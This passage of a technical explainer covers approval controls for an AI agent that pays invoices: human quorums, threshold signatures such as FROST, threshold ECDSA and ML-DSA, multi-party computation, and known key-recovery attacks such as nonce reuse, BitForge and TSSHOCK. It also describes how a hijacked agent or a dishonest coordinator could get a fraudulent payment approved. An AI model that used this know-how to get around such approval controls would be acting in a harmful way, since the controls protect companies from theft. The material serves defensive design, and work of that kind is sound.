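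Other factors the approvers may share include a laptop model with an unpatched flaw, an IT team that can install software on all their machines, and a manager. They may also be unavailable for the same reason. Three people who each answer 90% of the time on ordinary days may all be at the same conference when the invoice falls due.

### Collusion, diffused responsibility and differing displays

Two dishonest approvers can satisfy a 2-of-3 rule with valid signatures. Schrock states that a quorum cannot prevent this and forbids implementers from claiming that it can. The signatures do leave a record of who approved what, which may deter people who expect an investigation. NIST suggests rotating the duty so that a dishonest employee can't be sure who the other approver will be. Choosing approvers from different departments also helps, because they would then have to conspire across reporting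 lines.

A more ordinary danger is that each approver relies on the others. Suppose one careful reviewer catches a fraudulent invoice 70% of the time. If two reviewers work independently with the same care and both must approve, the fraud gets through 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If each relaxes because a colleague is also checking, and catches only 40% of such invoices, the fraud gets through 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, compared with 30% for one careful reviewer. A second signature can therefore reduce safety, though these figures are also illustrative.

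Schrock proposes reserving quorums for rare and serious actions and monitoring how long people take to sign and how often they refuse. The collecting service can record when each approver received, opened and approved a request, and the enforcement point can discount an approval that arrives seconds after the request was opened. Someone who controls the collecting service can falsify those times, so they are weaker evidence than the signatures. Giving each approver a different question may help more, because no approver can then assume that another has done their part. For example, the purchasing manager could check the bank account against the contract while the finance director confirms that the company owes the money.

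The company also has to decide whether one refusal stops a payment. Under a 2-of-3 rule, if the purchasing manager declines, the agent can still get the payment approved by the other two. If three independent reviewers each miss the fraud 30% of the time, at least two of them miss it 21.6% of the time, compared with 9% when there are two reviewers and both must approve. EP-QUORUM lets an approver sign a refusal, which leaves evidence of the objection and can never turn into an approval. If one refusal stops the payment, a single hijacked or stubborn approver can block everything, but when a payment is hard to recover, a delay usually does less harm than a theft.

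An attacker who controls the collecting service can also show each approver different information. The service might tell the purchasing manager that finance has verified the new account, and tell the finance director that purchasing has. Both then sign the correct digest, although neither department has verified the account. Schrock recommends that the enforcement point flag differences between the approvers' contexts and that later approvers see the earlier decisions. For this to work, the director has to see the manager's signed approval through software that the attacker doesn't control. The two would also discover the lie if they spoke by phone.

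### Delay and missing approvers

Each approver reviews the whole action and signs separately. If checking an invoice takes five minutes, a 2-of-3 quorum uses at least ten minutes of staff time, and fifteen if all three people check it. Approval is complete when the second-fastest person signs, or the slowest if the quorum is 3-of-3. Verifying the extra signatures takes a negligible fraction of a second, so the number of actions a quorum can handle depends entirely on how quickly the approvers work. AWS advises against multi-party approval for operations that need immediate execution.

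The time window makes this harder. EP-QUORUM's 15-minute default gives an attacker little time to corrupt a second approver after the first signs, but few executives answer 90% of requests that quickly. Snowflake's requests stay open for three days by default, according to Classmethod. For a supplier payment, a few hours is probably a reasonable compromise, with the conditions rechecked before the money is sent.

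If one of three approvers loses a security key under a 2-of-3 rule, the other two can still authorize payments, whereas a single approver without a spare key could not. The company should still replace the key quickly, because until then both remaining approvers must sign every payment. Replacing it means changing the list of approvers, and that change needs as much protection as the payments do. According to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, a change to an active team takes effect only if the team approves it. But if two of the three approvers lose their keys at the same time, there may be too few people left to approve the replacements. The company therefore needs a recovery procedure, which attackers will also look for.

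AWS's *Create an approval team* requires at least three approvers and recommends setting the approval threshold below the team's size. Teams become less responsive as people leave or stop reading their messages. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to send a test request to find out who still responds, according to AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026).

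### A two-person check in the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act will require at least two people to confirm the output of remote biometric identification systems. The European Commission's *Recital 17* describes these systems as identifying people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. For example, a stadium's cameras might match a visitor's face to a list of banned fans. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the stadium may not act on the match until two or more people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

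The two-person requirement exists because a wrong match can harm someone, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The two people may belong to the same organization, and one may be the system's operator. This is looser than EP-QUORUM, which excludes whoever started the request. Article 14(5) doesn't call for signatures or separate keys. The requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

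The rule will apply to this group of high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, under an amending regulation of July 2026 published on EUR-Lex. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date. Systems already on the market by then come under the rule only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 14(5) does not cover an agent that pays invoices or deletes databases, so the company decides whether to require a second person for those actions.

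## Threshold signatures: one key held in shares

A bank or blockchain account that accepts only one signature can't use a quorum of separate signatures. If one person or server holds the signing key, one theft is again enough to take control of the account. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) describes a blockchain key as a bearer asset, because whoever holds it controls the funds, and says this risk has pushed custody systems toward threshold and multi-party signing.

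A threshold signature is an ordinary-looking signature that t of n holders produce together without assembling the private key. Each holder has a share of the key, called a key share, and fewer than t shares reveal nothing about the key. For the $500,000 supplier payment, the finance director, the purchasing manager and the head of accounting could hold one share each. Any two could sign, and the bank would see one signature under the company's usual public key.

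### Splitting a key into shares

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a key. In the 2-of-3 case, it works because two points determine a straight line and one point does not.

The example below uses arithmetic modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after division by 11, so 13 becomes 2. Dividing by 2 means multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves 1. Suppose the private key is s = 7. A dealer, the party that creates the shares, picks a random slope, here 3, and forms the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The key is the line's value at x = 0. The shares are its values at 1, 2 and 3:

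- Holder 1 gets f(1) = 10.
- Holder 2 gets f(2) = 13 = 2.
- Holder 3 gets f(3) = 16 = 5.

To recover the key, holders 1 and 3 multiply their shares by coefficients that depend only on which holders take part:

λ₁ = 3 / (3 − 1) = 3 × 6 = 18 = 7

λ₃ = 1 / (1 − 3) = 1 / 9 = 5

s = 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95 = 7

λ₁ equals the key only by coincidence. Without another share, holder 1 knows only that the line passes through the point (1, 10). For each possible key from 0 to 10, exactly one line passes through that point, so the share reveals nothing about the key. A higher threshold needs a curve with more random coefficients. A 3-of-5 scheme, for example, uses a parabola.

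Numbers this small give no security, since anyone could try all eleven keys. Real systems work modulo a prime of about 2²⁵² or more.

Shamir's method alone doesn't protect a key in use. If the holders send their shares to one computer to sign a payment, that computer briefly has the whole key, and malware on it can keep a copy.

### FROST, step by step

FROST lets the holders of key shares sign jointly without ever reassembling the key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies it for Schnorr signatures, a widely used family that includes Ed25519.

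The protocol needs a way to publish a value computed from a secret number without revealing the number. In the example, the public value for a secret number x is 2ˣ modulo 23, so the private key 7 has the public key 2⁷ = 128 ≡ 13 (mod 23). With the much larger numbers used in real systems, nobody knows a practical way to recover x from the public value. FROST normally uses points on an elliptic curve instead of powers of 2, but the steps are the same.

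A program called the coordinator chooses the signers and passes messages between them. It holds no secret. Here holders 1 and 3 sign.

1. **Nonce commitments.** Each signer i picks two random secret numbers, the nonces dᵢ and eᵢ, and sends their public counterparts to the coordinator. Holder 1 picks 1 and 7, and holder 3 picks 9 and 2.
2. **The message.** The coordinator sends both signers the message m, such as the payment record, and the list of all commitments. Each signer confirms that its own commitments are on the list and that it is willing to sign m.
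3. **Binding factors.** Each signer hashes the public key, the message, the whole list and a signer's identifier to get that signer's binding factor ρᵢ. Suppose the results are 2 and 4. The effective nonces kᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ are then 1 + 2 × 7 = 15 = 4 and 9 + 4 × 2 = 17 = 6.
4. **The challenge.** Everyone can combine the commitments into R, the public counterpart of 4 + 6 = 10. In the example, R = 2¹⁰ = 12 modulo 23. The challenge c is a hash of R, the public key and the message. Suppose it is 2.
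5. **The responses.** Each signer computes zᵢ = kᵢ + λᵢsᵢc, where sᵢ is its share. Holder 1 gets 4 + 7 × 10 × 2 = 144 = 1, and holder 3 gets 6 + 5 × 5 × 2 = 56 = 1. Both then delete their nonces.
6. **Aggregation.** The coordinator adds the responses, z = 1 + 1 = 2, and publishes the signature (R, z) = (12, 2).

A single signer with the whole key 7 and the nonce 10 would have computed the same response, 10 + 2 × 7 = 24, which is 2 modulo 11. During threshold signing, the whole key never appears on any machine. The bank checks as usual whether 2ᶻ equals R × 13ᶜ modulo 23. The left side is 2² = 4, and the right side is 12 × 13² = 2,028, which is also 4 modulo 23.

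FROST's binding factors prevent a forgery that worked against earlier schemes. An attacker could open many signing sessions at once and combine the honest signers' responses into a signature on a message nobody had approved. The binding factors tie each response to one message and one list of commitments, so responses from different sessions can't be combined this way.

According to Connolly and colleagues, an attacker who controls the coordinator and up to t − 1 signers still can't forge a signature. However, the attacker can ask the remaining signers to sign a harmful message, and under the protocol it is up to them to refuse.

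### Why a nonce must never serve twice

Suppose holder 1 uses the effective nonce 4 again for another payment, whose challenge is 5. The new response is 4 + 7 × 10 × 5 = 354 = 2. Anyone who has both responses can subtract them, and the nonce cancels:

2 − 1 = 7 × s₁ × (5 − 2), so 1 = 10 × s₁, and s₁ = 10.

That is holder 1's share. In the full protocol the binding factor changes with each message, so an attacker has to solve for two nonces and the share, which generally takes three responses instead of two. If the attacker already holds another share under a 2-of-3 rule, the stolen share lets them reconstruct the key.

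A poor source of random numbers can cause nonce reuse. So can a routine restore of a signing server, if the snapshot was taken between the commitment and the response. FROST signers therefore derive each nonce from 32 fresh random bytes mixed with the key share, and they must delete the nonce after one use. The coordinator can also keep a list of past commitments and reject repeats.

Software that signs alone with Ed25519 normally computes its nonce from the key and the message, so it doesn't depend on random numbers. Doing the same in a group could expose an honest signer's key share. A dishonest signer could request signatures on the same message more than once, changing only its own commitments each time. The challenge would then change while the honest signer's nonces stayed the same.

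### When a signer aborts

Every signer chosen for a session has to finish it correctly. If holder 3 sends a wrong response, the final signature fails verification. The coordinator can then test each response against the public counterpart of that holder's share, identify holder 3, and start again with holders 1 and 2, using fresh nonces. This works only if the coordinator knows for certain who sent each message.

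If an approver doesn't respond, FROST can't tell whether she refused the payment, lost her connection or stepped away. The company's software needs a time limit and a separate way to record a refusal, so that the coordinator doesn't mistake an objection for a fault and ask the other key-share holders to sign instead.

Connolly and colleagues point to ROAST, an additional protocol that lets signing continue when some participants fail. A newer variant, FaFROST, runs a step to identify misbehaving signers only after a session fails. Its designers, writing in NIST's *TCPT2* (2026), the record of a July workshop, consider this identification critical for deployment because one misbehaving signer could otherwise stall the group indefinitely. They also note that FROST is difficult to prove secure, under standard assumptions, against an attacker who chooses which signers to compromise while the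 protocol runs, which is a difficulty with the proof rather than a known attack.

### Creating the key, with and without a dealer

The simplest way to create the shares is to have one trusted machine generate the key, split it and send each holder a share over a secure channel. That machine has the whole key. It must use good random numbers, keep the key confidential and delete it afterward, and the holders cannot confirm the deletion.

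The holders can at least check that their shares belong together. The dealer publishes the counterparts of the key and the slope, which in the example are 2⁷ = 13 and 2³ = 8, modulo 23. Holder 3, whose share is 5, computes 2⁵ = 9 and checks that 13 × 8³ gives the same result, again modulo 23. A wrong share would fail this check. The holders must also confirm that they all received the same published values, since a dishonest dealer could send them different ones.

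Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each holder picks a random line and sends every holder, including itself, one point on that line. Each holder then adds up the points it has received.

| | Secret line | Point for holder 1 | Point for holder 2 | Point for holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1 | 2 + x | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Holder 2 | 4 + 5x | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Holder 3 | 1 + 8x | 9 | 6 | 3 |
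| Sum | 7 + 3x | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The sums are the same three shares as before, but nobody has seen the key, 7, because each holder knows only one of the three numbers that add up to it (2, 4 and 1). Practical protocols also make each holder prove that it knows its number. Otherwise, the last holder to contribute could choose a value that cancels out the others' and take control of the key.

Connolly and colleagues describe only the dealer method and leave distributed generation to other protocols. Distributed generation is worth the extra work for a key that controls large payments, because a compromised dealer defeats every later precaution.

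### Refreshing shares and replacing a lost one

An attacker might steal one share in March and another in September. A share refresh between the two thefts makes the first stolen share useless. The holders add a random line that passes through zero, such as 4x, to the existing line. Their shares change from 10, 2 and 5 to 3, 10 and 6, but the key is still 7 and the bank's public key stays the same. An attacker who combines holder 1's old share with holder 3's new one gets 7 × 10 + 5 × 6 = 100 = 1 instead of 7. In practice, each holder contributes part of the added line, so none of them knows all of it.

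Suppose next that holder 2's laptop fails and the share is gone. Any two points determine the line, so the other holders can calculate the missing one:

f(2) = 6 × 10 + 6 × 5 = 90 = 2

Holders 1 and 3 first agree on a random number, say 4, to hide their terms, which are 60 = 5 and 30 = 8 modulo 11. Otherwise, holder 2 could divide each term by 6 and recover their shares. Holder 1 sends 5 + 4 = 9 and holder 3 sends 8 − 4 = 4. Holder 2 adds these to get 13 = 2 and learns nothing else. If a thief may have the laptop, the group should then refresh all the shares.

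A refresh protects the key only if the holders erase their old shares. Two former employees who each kept a share from before the refresh can still sign together, because the refresh doesn't change the key. To be certain of removing them, the company has to create a new key and give the bank the new public key. With separate signatures, it would only have to delete their public keys from its enforcement point. The company also needs a new key if two of the three shares are lost, because the remaining share can't restore them.

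FROST's specification doesn't include refresh or recovery, so a buyer should ask how a product does both.

### Rounds and signing times

Signing with FROST takes two rounds of messages. The specification contains no timings, but the distance between signers probably affects signing time more than the arithmetic does. If a message and its reply take, say, 80 milliseconds between data centers, two rounds take 160 milliseconds, and signing 2,000 actions a day one after another takes a little over five minutes. The nonce commitments don't depend on the message being signed, so signers can exchange them in advance, although Connolly and colleagues leave single-round variants out of the specification.

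Published measurements exist for threshold versions of other signature types. TALUS, a threshold scheme for the post-quantum signature ML-DSA, reported 4.09 milliseconds per signature to NIST in July 2026. The figure is self-reported and gives little indication of signing time when signers are on different continents.

These speeds apply only when machines sign automatically. A person's review takes as long as it does with separate signatures.

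### What the bank gains and the record loses

Software that verifies Ed25519 signatures can check one produced by FROST without any change. The signature is 64 bytes, however many people took part. The company can replace an approver or refresh the shares without telling the bank. Outsiders can't tell from the signature how many approvers there are, whereas a multi-signature contract on a blockchain publicly lists the approving addresses.

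In exchange, the signature no longer shows who approved. Shares 1 and 3 can produce a signature under the key 7, and so can shares 1 and 2, but the signature doesn't reveal which pair was used. After a fraudulent payment, an auditor with only the signature knows that at least two shares took part but not which ones. The coordinator can log which holders responded, but someone who controls the coordinator can alter the log.

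A company can have both a single signature and a record of who approved the action. Each approver signs the action digest with a personal security key, and the machine that holds the approver's share responds only after verifying that signature. The bank receives one signature, and the company keeps the personal ones. But anyone who breaks into that machine can use its share without the approver, so the personal signature protects the record better than it protects the share.

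The extra machine is often unavoidable because security keys built for WebAuthn produce complete signatures, not responses computed from a share. The director's share would therefore usually be in an app on her phone or on a server, and she would lose some of the protection of a key that can't leave its device.

### Shares that sign without a reviewer

A valid threshold signature proves that software with enough shares ran the protocol, but not that several people looked at the payment. If three servers hold the three shares and sign every request they receive, their signature looks the same as one from three directors who checked the payment carefully. Schrock makes this distinction in EP-QUORUM under the heading "Human quorum is not threshold secret custody".

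Three automatic servers help against theft, because a thief has to break into two of them, but not against a fraudulent payment that a hijacked agent submits through the normal route. Connolly and colleagues recommend that each signer check the content of what it signs, so that it doesn't become a "signing oracle", a service that signs anything on request. In a digital currency, for example, a signer might confirm that the stakeholders intended the transaction.

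By default, FROST signs the full message rather than a hash of it, so every signer receives the complete payment record and can check the amount and the account. If a company sends only the hash, signers can't check these details unless each of them gets the record separately and recomputes the hash.

As with human approvers, a weak point shared by all three servers, such as the same rule software or one administrator's account, would undo much of the benefit of having three.

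### Share layouts for an agent

Suppose the agent holds one share of the signing key, a server that checks the company's payment rules holds another, and the finance director holds the third. Under a 2-of-3 rule, any two of them can sign without the third.

| Pair | What it can do | How an attacker could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and rule server | Pay without asking a person | Hijack the agent, then find a payment the rules allow or break into the server |
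| Agent and director | Pay without any rule check | Hijack the agent and deceive the director |
| Rule server and director | Pay without the agent | Deceive the director and satisfy or break into the server |

The first pair is convenient for routine invoices but dangerous for a $500,000 payment. The mathematics is the same for both payments, so only the server's rules can require the director's consent for the larger one. An attacker who controls both the agent and the server can authorize either payment without any person's consent.

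A company can make a party mandatory by giving it more shares. With four shares and a threshold of three, the director might hold two while the agent and the server hold one each. Every signature then requires the director and at least one of the other two.

| Aim | Agent | Server | Director | Second director | Threshold | Smallest groups that can sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 2 | Every pair |
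| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 3 | All three together |
| Director mandatory | 1 | 1 | 2 | – | 3 | Director with agent or server |
| Rule server mandatory | 1 | 2 | 1 | – | 3 | Server with agent or director |
| At least one director | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Either director with any other party |

Losing a mandatory party's shares also stops all signing. If the only director loses a phone with two of the four shares, the remaining two are not enough to sign or to rebuild the missing ones. The layout with two directors avoids this because four of its six shares remain after the loss of one phone, but it also allows the two directors to pay without the rule server.

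Perhaps the agent should not hold a share at all. It reads emails and documents from strangers, so it is probably easier to take over than the other parties. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of controlling the agent and a 2% chance each of controlling the server and the director, all independent. The chance of controlling at least two of the three is about 0.82%. If a second director, also at 2%, holds the share instead of the agent, the chance falls about sevenfold to 0.12%, the same as for separate signatures under a 2-of-3 rule. These inputs are illustrative, but the agent does not need a share in any case, since it can submit requests through an ordinary login.

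A sensible arrangement for high-consequence actions gives the agent no share and requires the rule server to take part. If the server holds two shares and each of two directors holds one, a threshold of four requires all three to take part, while a threshold of three requires only the server and either director. Routine payments can use a different key that controls an account with little money in it, so that making them convenient doesn't weaken protection for the main account.

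### The state of standardization

FROST has a stable public specification but isn't an official standard. Connolly and colleagues published the specification as an informational document through the Internet Research Task Force, the research counterpart of the IETF.

In January 2026, NIST issued the final version of its call for threshold schemes, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026). NIST invites teams to submit designs with open-source code, performance measurements and notes on patents. It aims to build a public collection of reference material for experts to examine, which may inform later recommendations. Acceptance into the collection doesn't make a design a NIST standard.

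If a submitted design is for one of NIST's existing signature types, ordinary verification software must accept its signatures. Submissions must also prove security against signers who actively cheat and discuss how to recover after a break-in, which is the purpose of share refresh.

Teams must present a preview before submitting a full package. NIST lists 60 preview writeups: 26 from the first round, 10 from the second and 24 from the third. They include FROST, FaFROST and several other threshold Schnorr schemes, as well as work on encryption and other techniques unrelated to signing. One entry, TORTL, covers distributed key generation.

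The timetable has slipped. Brandão and Peralta set 19 October 2026 as the deadline for complete packages and expected a first NIST report in about 2027. NIST has since said it will confirm the package deadlines only after the third round of talks, which it scheduled to end on 13 October. It has not announced a new date.

The TALUS team had to change its design after other researchers described an attack that recovered the key from an earlier version. A company should therefore be wary of using a new threshold scheme for payments just because it appears on NIST's list.

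FROST is also vulnerable to a sufficiently powerful quantum computer, as ordinary Schnorr signatures are. NIST plans to disallow the quantum-vulnerable signatures in its current standards by 2035. The risk is small for a payment approval that expires in an afternoon, but the key behind it may stay in use for years, so the company needs a way to change the public key at the bank before 2035.

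## Multi-party computation: signing and checking rules without assembling the secret

Multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a result from their secret inputs without revealing those inputs to one another. In threshold signing, for example, the inputs are key shares and the result is a signature. According to Alqithami's *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, threshold signing is the most widely deployed use of MPC in cryptocurrency wallets. Parties can also use MPC to check something about secret data, such as whether a $500,000 payment would take a company over its daily limit.

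The amount of work depends on the calculation. Adding secrets is easy, because each party can work on its own share and anyone can then add up the results. FROST is fast because a Schnorr signature needs only sums. To multiply two secrets, or to compare a secret with a limit, the parties have to exchange messages.

Two important signature types need these harder steps. ECDSA multiplies two secrets. *Improving threshold ECDSA and its applications to AI Agents* (Reis and Santos, 2025) reports that 74 of the top 100 cryptocurrencies use it. ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, checks whether numbers that depend on the secret key are within fixed limits.

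### Multiplying two secrets for ECDSA

An ECDSA signer has a private key x and picks a fresh secret nonce k for each signature. The public counterpart of k is R, which supplies a number r. The rest of the signature is

s = k⁻¹ × (H(m) + r × x),

where H(m) is the hash of the message. Writing w for k⁻¹ turns this into s = w × H(m) + r × (w × x). H(m) and r are public, so a holder with a share of w can compute its part of the first term alone. The difficulty is w × x, because both numbers are secret and no holder has the whole of either.

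In the earlier example, modulo 11, three holders had shares of the key 7. When holders 1 and 3 multiply their shares by the coefficients from that example, they get 4 and 3, which add up to 7. Suppose they also pick 2 and 3 as their shares of w, so that w is 5. Then

w × x = (2 + 3) × (4 + 3) = 2 × 4 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 4 + 3 × 3.

Holder 1 can compute 2 × 4 alone, and holder 3 can compute 3 × 3 alone. The two middle terms each combine a number from one holder with a number from the other. The holders can compute these terms with Paillier encryption, which lets anyone multiply an encrypted number by a number they know, and add to it, without decrypting it. The exchange for 2 × 3 goes as follows.

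1. Holder 1 encrypts its 2 under its own key and sends the result to holder 3.
2. Holder 3 multiplies the hidden number by 3, subtracts a random number, here 10, and sends the result back.
3. Holder 1 decrypts it and gets 6 − 10 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11.

Holder 1 now has 7 and holder 3 has 10. These add up to 17, which is 6 modulo 11, the term they wanted, and neither has learned the other's number. The same exchange for 3 × 4, which is 1 modulo 11, might leave holder 1 with 5 and holder 3 with 7. Holder 1's share of w × x is then 8 + 7 + 5 = 20, or 9 modulo 11, and holder 3's is 9 + 10 + 7 = 26, or 4 modulo 11. The shares add up to 13, or 2 modulo 11, which matches 5 × 7 = 35 modulo 11.

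The holders have shares of w, but R is the public counterpart of 1/w, so they need another joint product to find it. They pick shares of a random mask γ, here 8, and publish w × γ = 40 ≡ 7 (mod 11), which reveals nothing about w as long as γ stays secret. The public counterpart of γ is 2⁸ ≡ 3 (mod 23). Raising 3 to the power 1/7, which is 8 modulo 11, gives R = 6, so r is also 6.

If H(m) is 4, holder 1 contributes 2 × 4 + 6 × 9 = 62 ≡ 7 (mod 11) and holder 3 contributes 3 × 4 + 6 × 4 = 36 ≡ 3 (mod 11). The sum of their contributions is the signature's second part, s = 10. A single signer with the whole key would get the same number, 5 × (4 + 6 × 7) = 230 ≡ 10 (mod 11).

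*Threshold ECDSA in Three Rounds* (Doerner, Kondi and colleagues, 2023) replaces Paillier encryption with oblivious transfer, in which one party offers two values and the other receives one of them without the first learning which. HashCloak's *(t, n) case from Doerner et al. (2023)* describes how the parties compute the products k × φ and φ × x, where φ is a random mask. Dividing (φ × H(m) + r × φ × x) by (k × φ) then cancels the mask and gives s.

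### Rounds and signing times for ECDSA

A protocol called CGGMP, after its authors' initials, has become something of a standard for threshold ECDSA. Its current version, from 2024, takes four rounds of messages. The parties can run the first three, called presigning, before they know what they will sign.

Reis and Santos estimate that presigning takes 1.33 seconds of arithmetic for three parties, compared with 1.66 seconds for the four-round protocol of 2021. They counted the protocol's slowest operations and multiplied by the time each takes on a MacBook. They left out everything else and did not time the protocol itself. Most of the total comes from Paillier encryption, whose largest operation takes about 500 times as long as one on an elliptic curve. At 1.33 seconds each, presigning for 2,000 payments would take about 44 minutes, and servers could do it overnight.

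Protocols that avoid Paillier encryption can be much faster. In a talk summary published by the investment firm a16z crypto, Shelat, one of Doerner's co-authors, describes signing in two or three rounds that runs "in milliseconds", with some of the work done in advance. *Threshold ECDSA in Two Rounds* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that needs only two rounds. It also addresses a weakness of comparable schemes, whose security margin shrinks as the number of unused presignatures grows. A company that uses one of those schemes should therefore prepare only a day's supply of presignatures at a time.

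Published timings are hard to compare. NEAR One (2026), a blockchain developer, points out that tests on one machine usually run the participants one after another, although real participants would work at the same time. This makes a protocol that needs more participants look slower than it would be in use. Such tests can also count one broadcast message several times.

### A check that depends on the secret in ML-DSA

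An ML-DSA response looks like a Schnorr response, z = y + c × s₁, where y is the nonce, c is the challenge and s₁ is part of the private key. In ML-DSA, however, y comes from a limited range, so an extreme value of z can reveal something about the key.

Suppose the nonce y lies between −10 and 10, c × s₁ is either 2 or −2, and the response is their sum. A response of 12 is possible only if c × s₁ is 2. If the signer publishes only responses from −8 to 8, each one is equally likely in both cases and doesn't reveal which value c × s₁ has. An ML-DSA signer therefore discards responses near the edge and starts again with a new nonce. Another check protects s₂, the other part of the key, by testing the part of an intermediate value that rounding removes.

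A single signer passes these checks in about 20% to 25% of attempts, according to *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (Kao, 2026). The checks take a single signer almost no computation. The s₂ check is harder for a group, which must find out whether a number is within the limit without anyone seeing it, since that number could expose the key.

Kao tested three ways to do this in January 2026. One uses a secure enclave, an area protected by the processor that runs code and holds keys where the rest of the machine can't reach them.

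| Who checks | Online rounds | Time per signature, 3-of-5 | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coordinator in a secure enclave | 3 | 5.8 ms | The enclave |
| The signers jointly, through MPC | 5 | 21.5 ms | No special hardware |
| Two designated computers, through MPC | 2 | 22.1 ms | At least one of the two being honest |
| One ordinary signer | None | About 0.5 ms | The signer's device |

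Kao measured these times himself, running all five parties on one laptop-class Intel processor and averaging 25 measurements for each result. The times include the three or four attempts that each signature took, but exclude network delays and preparing nonces. Results for the fully joint version varied by a factor of up to 14 between runs. That version took 46.3 milliseconds in a 2-of-3 test on three networked machines, longer than in the 3-of-5 test on one machine.

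Distance adds far more time. If each round takes 80 milliseconds between data centers, three attempts of five rounds each take 1.2 seconds, unless the software runs the attempts in parallel. Kao's version with two designated computers is designed for human approval. Signers prepare nonces in advance and can answer at any time within a window, such as five minutes.

### Fewer rounds, at a price

*TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) compares how many rounds several threshold ML-DSA schemes need. The thresholds for the first three schemes come from Kao's earlier paper.

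| Scheme | Online rounds | Thresholds supported |
|---|---|---|
| Quorus | 16 to 29 | No fixed limit |
| Trilithium | 14 per attempt | 2 |
| Efficient Threshold ML-DSA | 3 per attempt | Up to 6 |
| TALUS with an enclave | 1 | No fixed limit |
| TALUS with MPC | 2 | No fixed limit, but at least 2t − 1 parties |

Papers count rounds differently, and Kao's earlier paper gives six for Efficient Threshold ML-DSA (Celi, del Pino and colleagues, 2026), also called Mithril. Mithril avoids the joint check by giving the parties short key shares, so each party can accept or reject its own part. It is more practical than Kao and Chang's scheme for a company with three or five approvers, because their scheme has an unusual restriction.

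TALUS saves rounds by choosing nonces in advance. For about 32% of nonces at the middle security level, the intermediate value is so far from a rounding boundary that no possible s₂ could push it across. The parties keep only those nonces and skip the s₂ check during signing. Signatures are still correct without the check, but the check also hid s₂, so each signature now reveals a little about it.

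Kao and Chang therefore limit each key to about 8,000 or 16,000 signatures, depending on the security level. An agent that needs 2,000 signatures a day would reach the higher limit in about eight days. Refreshing the key shares does not reset the count, so the company has to replace the key. Kao and Chang recommend TALUS for rare, important signatures such as software releases.

They also prove a limit for a wider class of schemes, those that produce standard-format ML-DSA signatures using a nonce that is simply the sum of the parties' contributions. At the middle security level, an attacker can recover the key from roughly a billion of these signatures. Collecting that many would take more than a thousand years at 2,000 signatures a day.

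### Missing checks and stolen keys

MPC signing depends on each party proving that it followed the protocol. In the Paillier exchange, holder 3 computes on a value encrypted under holder 1's key. If holder 1 built that key dishonestly, the reply can reveal holder 3's secret.

This was the main flaw in BitForge, a group of vulnerabilities that the custody company Fireblocks disclosed in August 2023. Several wallet providers' software did not require proof that a party's Paillier key had the proper form, so one dishonest party could extract the others' shares over a number of signatures and assemble the whole key. The fix was to require that proof. In a separate BitForge flaw, some software for a two-party protocol kept signing after a failed attempt, although the protocol requires it to stop, and each failure revealed a little more of the key.

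The same month, the security firm Verichains disclosed TSSHOCK, which affected other threshold ECDSA software. This software included the proof, but programmers had weakened it. Some programs repeated it too few times, and others combined its values ambiguously before hashing them, so two different sets of values could produce the same hash input. Again, one dishonest party could recover the whole key. Developers fixed the software by restoring the full number of repetitions and encoding each value unambiguously.

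The 2026 attacks on TALUS exploited the design itself. In July, *Key-Recovery Attacks on TALUS* (Niot, 2026) showed that parties in the MPC version published values from which ordinary algebra could recover their key shares. Anyone who saw the key-generation messages could do this without corrupting a party. Niot also showed that the missing s₂ check exposed the key after a few hundred million signatures, and he expected better methods to need fewer. Niot co-authored the competing Mithril scheme, but Kao and Chang accepted his analysis. They changed the protocol so that parties no longer publish the revealing values, and they set the limit on signatures per key.

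*A Key-Recovery Attack on TALUS-MPC in TALUS v4* (Jo, August 2026) describes another gap. The fourth version let any sufficiently large group of signers use a prepared nonce, so a dishonest coordinator working with t − 1 parties could use the same nonce with two different groups and recover the key from the two responses. A rule against reusing one's own share did not prevent this, because each honest party had used its share only once. The current design ties each nonce to one fixed group.

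A company needs an independent review of the protocol and the code to find such flaws. Checking whether signatures verify won't reveal them, because flawed software produces valid signatures too. The company also needs a way to replace the key quickly.

### Porechna's dual-gate design

If the company controls the enforcement point, it can combine ordinary signatures with a separate joint calculation. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) proposes such a design with two checks, or gates. Each approver signs with an ordinary key, and the approvers together produce a "seal" that is valid for one operation.

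The move to post-quantum signatures motivates Porechna's design. A US executive order of June 2026 requires important federal systems to adopt them by the end of 2031, and one approved type, SLH-DSA, takes too much computation to sign with jointly. In Porechna's design nobody signs jointly, so changing the signature type only requires registering new public keys. Approvers can use different types during the change.

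The approvers create a batch of one-time slots in advance. For each slot, they jointly generate two secret numbers, k₁ and k₂, so that each approver has a share of both and nobody knows either number. Each approver also publishes a salted hash of their shares, which commits them to those shares without revealing them. A supplier payment then goes through these steps.

1. The software hashes the payment, the policy and the slot number into a number x.
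2. Each approver's software multiplies its share of k₁ by x and adds its share of k₂.
3. The approver signs a message that contains the result, the two shares and the salt.
4. The enforcement point verifies the signatures, checks the shares against the published hashes, and repeats each approver's calculation.
5. It combines the results into the seal, k₁ × x + k₂, marks the slot as used, and pays.

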